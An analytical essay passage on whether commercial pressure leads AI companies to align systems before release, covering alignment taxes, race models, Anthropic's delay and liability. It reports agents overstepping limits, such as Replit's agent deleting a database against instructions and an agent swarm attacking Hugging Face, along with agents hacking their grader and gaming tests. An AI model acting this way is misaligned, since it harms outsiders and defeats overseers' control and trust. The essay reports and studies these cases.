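If companies followed this advice, they would raise their reliability thresholds as they moved from assistants to autonomous agents. Some early cases are not encouraging. Replit's programming agent deleted a working database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Both had looked capable in internal assessments. The American aviation regulator, by contrast, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An AI company acting on commercial incentives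 alone can accept lower reliability in exchange for better performance, but an airline cannot miss the regulator's target to get a faster aeroplane.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

A threshold makes sense only if alignment comes in degrees. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a quantity that research can increase, and he warns against rounding a high value up to perfection, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while one would remain one.

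His figure of 99.99994% for each of a million dangerous operations comes from the same calculation, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. For a thousand operations, 99.94% would give the same result. A company that runs a thousand such operations can therefore accept a level of reliability that would be far too low for an economy running a million.

If all million operations use the same system, they may all be safe or all be dangerous, and one good judgement about its design would remove most of the doubt, so the calculation does not mean that somebody must check every operation to seven digits. But a misjudgement about the design would affect all of them.

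Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of misalignment, but he objected to calling a system only slightly misaligned if it kept its owners satisfied with each decision while moving further and further from what they really wanted. He saw this as a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. This drift may not show up in a single number. A bookkeeper who makes random ten-dollar mistakes might have the same error rate as one who moves ten dollars a day into his own account, but only the second one's errors all go in the same direction.

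### The ditch of danger

A system can be worth using at a level of reliability far below the level at which anyone should trust it. David Krueger, who wrote the ARCHES report with Critch, calls the range between these levels the "ditch of danger". In a short talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) says that nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system starts doing useful things and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, but it still does them imperfectly and its developers still don't know how it does them.

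Partial progress on reliability can increase the total harm, because customers use a more reliable system more. Suppose an agent corrupts its customer's records in one job out of five. A few companies try it on 50 jobs in total, see ten failures and give up. The developer then reduces the failure rate to one in 10,000, and customers start giving the agent a million jobs a day. The failure rate is 2,000 times lower, but the agent now corrupts records about 100 times a day.

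For ordinary faults, this trade may be worthwhile, because a million jobs a day are worth a lot and 100 sets of records can be restored from backups. Using a product also reveals faults that its developer missed, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Critch himself wrote in 2024 that he was glad OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public quickly, because it helped people understand what AI could do. So a system can become reliable while people are using it, if they can survive and correct its worst failures.

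Krueger worries that people will release systems that have a small chance of causing a catastrophe. He imagines a system that would earn him a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. He would like to think he wouldn't deploy it, but he expects that other people would if such systems exist. One release at those odds would probably do no harm. But a million independent releases would carry about a 63% chance of catastrophe, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own system was 99.9999% safe.

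### What alignment costs the developer

How well a company aligns a system before releasing it depends partly on what the company would lose by aligning it further. This loss is called the alignment tax. InstructGPT, for example, scored lower on some standard tests after alignment training. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, which he guessed had come to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to nearly three by the time he wrote.

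Leike would prefer to measure the performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up the lost performance, because that translates directly into money. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, the tax is 100%, or 10% if it needs to do this for only a tenth of its tasks. The tax can also be negative. Leike thought most of OpenAI's customers would probably have preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of similar size, even if OpenAI had used a lot of extra computing on the unaligned one.

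In Leike's view, each tax discourages a company even if it has no rivals. Customers will pay less for a weaker model, and every day of delay loses sales to people who would have bought the unaligned one. The two release rules lead to different predictions about whether a company will accept these taxes. Suppose the research that added 15 points to R also lowers S. If it lowers S by 5 points, Christiano's company releases after 16 months with R at 78. If it lowers S by 15, the company still releases at two years, with R at 85. If it lowers S by more than 15, the research delays release, and a company in a hurry will do without it. Critch's company looks only at R, so it would adopt the research however much it lowered S, which is the least believable part of treating reliability as the only factor.

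In his essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano frames the same problem as an efficiency gap. An efficient system does its tasks as cheaply and well as any system that people could build with the available technology. A safe system works as its users would want and leaves them in control of most of the money or influence it gains. In his simple model, a system's output depends on its efficiency, and its safety is the share of that output that the user gets.

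Suppose an unsafe system produces work worth $100 but diverts $5 of it to ends its user wouldn't endorse, while a safe system produces $90 and diverts nothing. A user who cares only about his own return will choose the unsafe system, because he gets $95 from it. If researchers raise the safe system's output to $98, he will switch, even though he is no more careful than before.

Christiano thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI systems, but probably couldn't handle a tenfold gap. He estimated that with a tenfold gap, the share of influence held by unsafe investments could grow 30 to 1,000 times in a decade. He therefore suggested that researchers aim for safe systems about 90% as efficient as the best available. He expected informal cooperation among AI researchers to make up for small gaps, partly because engineers prefer to work on projects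 they think are good for people. That preference may help a company recruit, but it is a different incentive from customer demand for alignment.

The gap might also widen as AI improves. In the economic model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), safety can become more expensive as performance rises. If a 1% gain in performance reduces safety by 0.5% for the same spending on safety, a company that doubles performance loses nearly 30% of its safety unless it spends more. According to the paper, buyers of some products, such as self-driving cars, insist on both performance and safety. Companies selling those products would have a reason to pay the rising cost.

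### Recent measurements of the tax

Most researchers measure the performance tax by testing a model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score before training minus the score after, so a model that improves has a negative tax. The largest recent losses have been in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

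In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. They tested two versions of the examples, one with long reasoning and one with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful questions.

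| Stage of training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After short, fixed refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost harmless but lowered its accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. A company selling a reasoning model could hardly accept such an enormous performance tax, even though the development tax was tiny, at about ten minutes of training on eight chips.

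The same training had different effects on other models. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, the examples with long reasoning reduced accuracy on the science test by only one point, but they reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. In a third model, LIMO, accuracy fell by eight points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Tests of a different method also gave uneven results. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss of reasoning ability under stronger alignment as slight. On school mathematics, Meta's Llama model fell only from 57.0 to 54.7, but Alibaba's Qwen model fell from 82.2 to 65.5. Both models improved on a test of truthfulness.

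Newer methods try to avoid the tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning together. At each step, their program works out how changing the parameters would improve safety and how it would improve reasoning. If the two changes conflict, the program removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. With only two parameters, suppose that reasoning calls for the change (1, 0) and safety for (−3, 4). The −3 would undo progress on reasoning, so the program makes the safety change (0, 4) instead. In general, for a reasoning change g and a conflicting safety change h, it uses

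h − [(h · g)/|g|²] g

where h · g is negative whenever the two conflict.

Sun and colleagues report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. The mathematics guarantees this only for very small steps. The program also discards part of the safety change, so little safety training may remain if the two aims conflict badly. To limit this, the program chooses reasoning examples that conflict as little as possible with the safety training. The method needs extra data and another language model to grade the answers, which turns some of the performance tax into a development tax.

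*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a simpler method, adding synthetic text to a model's pretraining data. The method required no new algorithm and barely affected general capabilities, and the paper argues that both features make a safety method more likely to be adopted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

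These results support the third premise, but the large losses in reasoning models came from training them to refuse harmful requests, which is only part of making a system do what its principal wants. One of the harmful questions in Huang and colleagues' study asked for a Spanish swear word. The original model answered correctly. After training on refusals with long reasoning, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong, which would have satisfied neither a developer who wanted it to refuse nor a user who wanted the word.

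Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer who pays the tax will have an aligned system, which LIMO's results show is not always true. He also thinks the term leaves out much of the cost of finding out whether a system is safe. His main example is keeping people involved in decisions, since an AI system may take milliseconds over a step that an organisation would discuss for weeks. Benchmark scores don't include this cost, which grows as AI becomes faster and cheaper. If an agent finishes a job in five minutes and a person then spends an hour checking it, the checked work takes 13 times as long. Where time is the main expense, that gap is wider than the tenfold one Christiano doubted society could handle.

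## Whether competing developers will wait

Whether the third premise holds depends on how developers respond to each other as well as on the release thresholds they would choose alone.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure from rivals. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

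Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are close in ability, and any of them can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions.

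Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both start at s = 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. It also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut would be equal.

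Neither team is more likely to win than before, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have got 0.5.

With n teams, a small cut in safety gains a team s × e/μ and costs it 1/n for each unit of safety it gives up. The teams settle where these are equal, at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

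Armstrong and his co-authors also considered the case in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The strongest team then always wins, and its safety depends on its lead. Suppose the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and e = 1. The leader can set s = 0.3, because its rival could then catch up only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose s = 0.1 and run a 90% risk of disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give in four cases.

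| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

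The leading AI companies know a lot about each other, since they publish test results and sell their AI systems to anyone who wants to try them. They are also close in capability. In the model, this combination leads to very low safety.

But the model leaves out customers. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, whereas RLHF made InstructGPT both better at following instructions and easier to sell. The model also has only one race with one prize, while an AI company sells its product every month and can lose business over a bad release. The model applies better to decisions about systems so powerful that customers would react too late to matter.

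### When each company would wait if the others did

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how customers, liability law and the fear of a bad reputation give companies reasons to be careful. It argues that competition can still lead companies to invest too little in safety, because a company that takes more care than its rivals may lose business to them. The paper names five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

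Two companies each decide whether to be cautious or to rush. The table shows one company's payoff, using invented numbers to illustrate the effect of each condition.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 8 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 7 | 4 |

The company does best by matching its rival. If it thinks the rival will be cautious with probability p, caution pays when

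8p + 1(1 − p) > 7p + 4(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 75%. High trust is a high value of p. Shared upside raises the 8, low exposure raises the 1, low advantage lowers the 7, and shared downside lowers the 4. If lawsuits and angry customers reduced the reward for rushing alone from 7 to 5, caution would pay at any p above 50%. If that reward were 9, the company should rush whatever it expected its rival to do, and no amount of trust would help.

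Commercial and legal pressure can make waiting rational without making it certain. Askell and her co-authors recommend correcting false beliefs that discourage waiting, such as the belief that companies can safely ignore safety risks, or exaggerated views of how much their interests conflict. That would help companies whose payoffs match the table, but not companies for which rushing alone really is worth 9.

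People playing a simplified version of the race behave much as this reasoning suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. An executive with a board, lawyers and customers may act differently, but the result suggests paying most attention to whichever company is behind.

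### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any company destroys all three companies' stakes. In the main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a single binding rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

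Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model chose to race at that speed. The model can therefore show what would have to be true if companies raced this fast, but not that they will.

Companies may hurry because they are impatient, or because each counts only its own third of the danger it creates. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce this total by about 0.083, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to roughly 73%. These two reasons together would make a company refuse the delay only if it reduced the total by less than 0.0075, so the rest of the hurry must come from wanting to reach the prize first.

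In Gan's model, if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Checking safety without limiting speed also does little to slow the race. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit. In the model, each company gains as much from speeding up after the accord as before. Even a rule that made every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would only lower the risk from 75% to 53.6%.

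Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries about capabilities immediately, since nobody could then pull ahead. Information makes things worse in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the teams there learn only how strong their rivals are and don't get their rivals' discoveries.

In other recent models, the outcome depends on the size of the risk. In one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), described by Gan, two firms race indefinitely if the risk of a shared disaster is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), also cited by Gan, show that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries' choice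 between a full pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It argues that self-interest could lead them to pause, though a country confident of winning might still race.

Gan leaves sales to customers out of the companies' payoffs to isolate the contest, so none of these results rules out that customers could push companies in the opposite direction. Evidence on that has to come from what companies do.

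### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

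CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had limited its own staff's use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

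Amodei described the six-week training delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its effect on AI progress looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

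The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised the slower speed in his comparison to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

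These estimates are of how much time the world gained, which may be very different from how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Anthropic's sacrifice also matters for the third premise, because it shows how much a company will give up to wait. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the sacrifice was small, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and had plenty of further work to do on them. Outsiders can't easily check this, though another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay.

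### Why Anthropic waited

The delay supports the commercial argument only if ordinary commercial pressure led to it. Some evidence suggests that it did. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company. But we can't tell from one morning's share price whether they liked the caution itself, expected it to please regulators or were reacting to something else.

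Amodei has a more general theory of how a careful company can make others more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is a real commercial incentive, since AI companies compete hard for good engineers. But it works only because many of those engineers care about safety, and it would fade if they stopped caring or left the field.

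Worried people have also put pressure on Anthropic more directly. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic has since begun moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security.

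Fear of regulation may also have played a part, since a company that expects new rules has good reason to show legislators a version it would accept. Voters' anger about AI and data centres had helped to define the midterm elections earlier that month, and CyberScoop notes that the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei announced the company's measures in an essay proposing a federal law, and he presented them as first steps towards following it.

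Anthropic's position in the race makes the delay less surprising. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slower race was also leading it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. A delay by a company that had fallen behind would be stronger evidence for the third premise.

Anthropic paused the release over misuse, which is possible even with a perfectly obedient model. Its willingness to hold models back for that reason shows that it takes harm to outsiders seriously, but this is weak evidence about whether a company will wait until a model is better aligned with its principal.

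The training delay is more relevant because alignment was one of its two main purposes. In the passage announcing it, Amodei says Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, and he doesn't mention customer demand. Concern about catastrophe and the prospect of regulation seem to explain the delay better than sales do, although the company's success has clearly made it easier to afford.

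### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

The companies' requests to governments may be better evidence than the delay. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He argued that this would give them time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

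OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a similar proposal. He called for common limits that developers commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). One of the limits would depend on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Companies that expected the market to reward them for waiting would have less need to bind their rivals. These proposals fit the situation Askell and her co-authors describe, in which each company prefers a careful industry but doesn't want to be careful alone. The leaders probably want rules partly because rules would protect their lead, but that motive also implies that they expect to lose something by slowing down on their own.

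Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by trying to stay at the frontier, Anthropic induces its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought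 the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining a model. Its spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

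The report gives some support to the third premise, since both companies have kept valuable products off the market. It relies on anonymous sources, who may be more worried than their colleagues, but neither company denied in its response that its unreleased models were a problem. The employees' fears also show that they are not certain the restraint will continue.

Staff at both companies and other researchers have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would remove most of the pressure the commercial argument depends on, because such a model would have no customers to complain, leave or sue, and no competitors eager to point out its faults. Outsiders might not even know it exists.

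The developer still has a reason to want its internal models aligned, because it is now the principal. Its researchers are expert users with full access to the system, and a model that sabotaged their experiments would waste their time. For obvious faults, this incentive may work better than pressure from customers. But the developer also gains the most from ignoring a fault that doesn't slow its researchers down, and it answers to nobody if it misjudges a hidden one.

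A lead over competitors can also grow fastest through internal use. A company that keeps a model from its customers loses revenue, but it can still use the model to build the next one. Pausing releases may even speed this up, if the company moves the computing power that would have served customers into research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by moving computing power from capabilities research to serving customers. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used for serving customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year.

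Among Anthropic's measures, only the 14-day wait and the limits on its own staff's use of a model deal directly with this problem. They also depend most on the company's own judgement, because no customer would notice if it dropped them.

A model can also cause harm outside the company while it is only used internally. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program grading their performance. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible. Amodei called the economic damage minimal, but said the incident was one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

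## Who pays when a misaligned system does harm

The fourth premise of the commercial argument is that those who decide to release a system bear the losses when it fails. Whether this holds depends mostly on whom the failure hurts. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran the agents that attacked it.

When Replit's agent deleted a working database, it harmed a customer, who could complain, ask for a refund or move to a competitor. Each of these costs Replit money, so the company had a reason to fix the fault. The Philadelphia police, who received an invented murder tip from a Claude model, had not bought anything from Anthropic, so they could not put the same financial pressure on it.

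Suppose a fault in an AI agent costs each customer $30 a month and costs other people $300 a month per customer. The developer can remove it for $50 a month per customer. Customers will pay at most $30 a month more for the repaired agent, so the developer leaves the fault in, although removing it would prevent $330 a month in losses per customer. If the fault cost each customer $60 a month, the developer would remove it and everyone else would benefit for free.

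Outsiders are therefore fairly safe from faults that also annoy customers, such as a general tendency to ignore instructions. They are much less safe from faults that customers don't notice or that even benefit the customer, as when an agent finishes a job by breaking into a stranger's server.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, classes such externalities as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace. A few AI models also underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can spread to all of them.

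Not all of this counts against the fourth premise. One of the examples is sexual imagery that people make of others without consent, which a system that obeys its user would still produce.

Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. This suggests that companies take some account of harm to outsiders even when no customer demands it. But the frameworks typically lack the numerical limits on risk that the nuclear and aviation industries set, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

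### Krueger's billion-dollar system

The gap between the harm a developer bears and the harm to society is widest for catastrophes. Krueger imagines a system that earns its developer a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths. If the developer has a million customers and 5,000 employees, customers account for about one of those deaths and employees for 0.005. Nearly all the rest would be people who had no dealings with the developer.

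American government agencies value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars when they assess safety rules. At 10 million each, the 8,000 expected deaths cost 80 billion dollars, or 80 times what the developer earns. By the same measure, the developer's own risk of dying costs 10 dollars, and the combined risk to all employees and customers costs about 10 million. A developer who counted all these private costs would still expect to gain about 990 million dollars.

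Even the harm that falls on customers would hardly affect sales. A customer who refuses to buy a system is in almost as much danger as before, because other people still use it. She therefore has little reason to pay more for a safer one, and this would be true even if everyone in the world were a customer. Customers can't avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone by refusing to buy the product, as they can avoid a plane crash by not flying. Krueger calls existential safety, meaning safety from human extinction, a common good that nobody has a proper incentive to pay for.

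The people who run AI companies may care about strangers. A billion dollars spread over 8,000 expected deaths is $125,000 per death, so anyone who would give up more than that to save a stranger's life should refuse to release the system. Many people might refuse, but for moral rather than commercial reasons, and this would protect the world only if everyone able to release such a system also refused.

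No developer could measure a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. Developers might see no sign of danger in any test and believe the risk was zero. If the risk were one in a hundred, it would be easier to detect and their own lives would be in more danger, so self-interest would offer more protection. But the expected deaths would rise to 80 million, and employees and customers would still account for only about 10,000 of them.

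Companies that agreed on a common pace would not necessarily correct this. The common rule in Gan's model of a race leaves out losses to anyone but the companies.

### What liability can reach

The law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders. If a developer has to compensate every victim in full, its expected payout equals the expected harm, and it saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Victims then have some of the influence over the developer that customers already have.

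This works only up to the value of the company. Take the earlier developer with 2 billion dollars and a 1% chance of a 50-billion-dollar accident. An extra audit would cost 50 million dollars and halve the chance of the accident. This would save the world 250 million in expected damage, so a company that could pay for the whole accident would buy the audit. The developer with 2 billion would go bankrupt in any such accident, so the audit saves it only 10 million and it does without. In general, a company's expected liability is

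p × min(H, W)

where p is the chance of the accident, H is the harm and W is what the company owns. Once H is larger than W, making the accident even worse costs the company nothing.

Insurance can raise the limit on how much a company can pay for harm, but it can't remove it. When American companies began to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor. In 1957 Congress agreed to cover another $500 million and capped the industry's liability at the total of $560 million.

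Liability would barely deter a company from deploying Krueger's system. If the odds of a disaster were one in a million, a company worth 500 billion dollars that was certain to lose all of it afterward would face an expected loss of only 500,000 dollars. And after human extinction, there would be no courts or claimants. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous expert argues that developers could make trillions of dollars from AI that might also cause human extinction, and would never be held liable for the deaths. The expert blames "privatized profits but socialized harms" for making developers rush and spend too little on safety.

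Smaller harms can also be hard to bring to court. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built the application, the one that deployed it and the user.

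Lawsuits against OpenAI will test how well liability works when a company can afford to pay for the harm. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company, each in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about these risks, and want penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

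Lawsuits could cost AI companies enough to affect their incentives. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a similar use of consumer protection law won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits and earlier suits by Florida and British Columbia.

If the states win, agreeableness will carry a financial penalty, although users' ratings and A/B tests rewarded it. That would support the fourth premise for harms of this kind, because "by default" includes existing law. Conditions for liability are favourable here, since the alleged victims include many of OpenAI's own users, some of whom kept records of their conversations, and the company has the money to pay. But liability is slow. OpenAI's staff were worrying about ChatGPT's tone in early 2025, and the company has since released several generations of models.

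The lawsuits also address harm to people who may never have opened ChatGPT, as in the allegation reported in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Xinhua reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values. A court order like that could work where damages can't, because it would apply before any harm and would not depend on the company's wealth. But it would be much closer to new regulation than to ordinary commercial pressure, and it is unclear whether a court would grant it under consumer protection law.

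### Can prices restrain a misaligned agent?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that companies are already using misaligned AI agents and asks whether market prices limit the damage.

The model economy has many identical firms, each with an amount A of AI capacity, which one can think of as computing time. An AI agent uses b of it on an unauthorised task and leaves A − b for useful work. The unauthorised task might be making software pass its tests without solving the problem the owner cares about. The agent chooses b to maximise

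m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b), where f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit, which the agent values to some extent. The function f is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, a proxy that is worth nothing to the owner. The larger ψ is, the more the agent cares about this score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. X is the total capacity that agents divert across the economy. A higher X raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm, for example because agents damage systems that many firms share. m(X) is the fraction of profits that firms can expect to keep, given this risk.

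Diverting one more unit costs the agent m(X)Π_a, where Π_a is the profit from the last unit of useful capacity. It adds f′(b) = ψ/(b₀ + b) to the proxy score. The agent goes on diverting until the two are equal:

m(X)Π_a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

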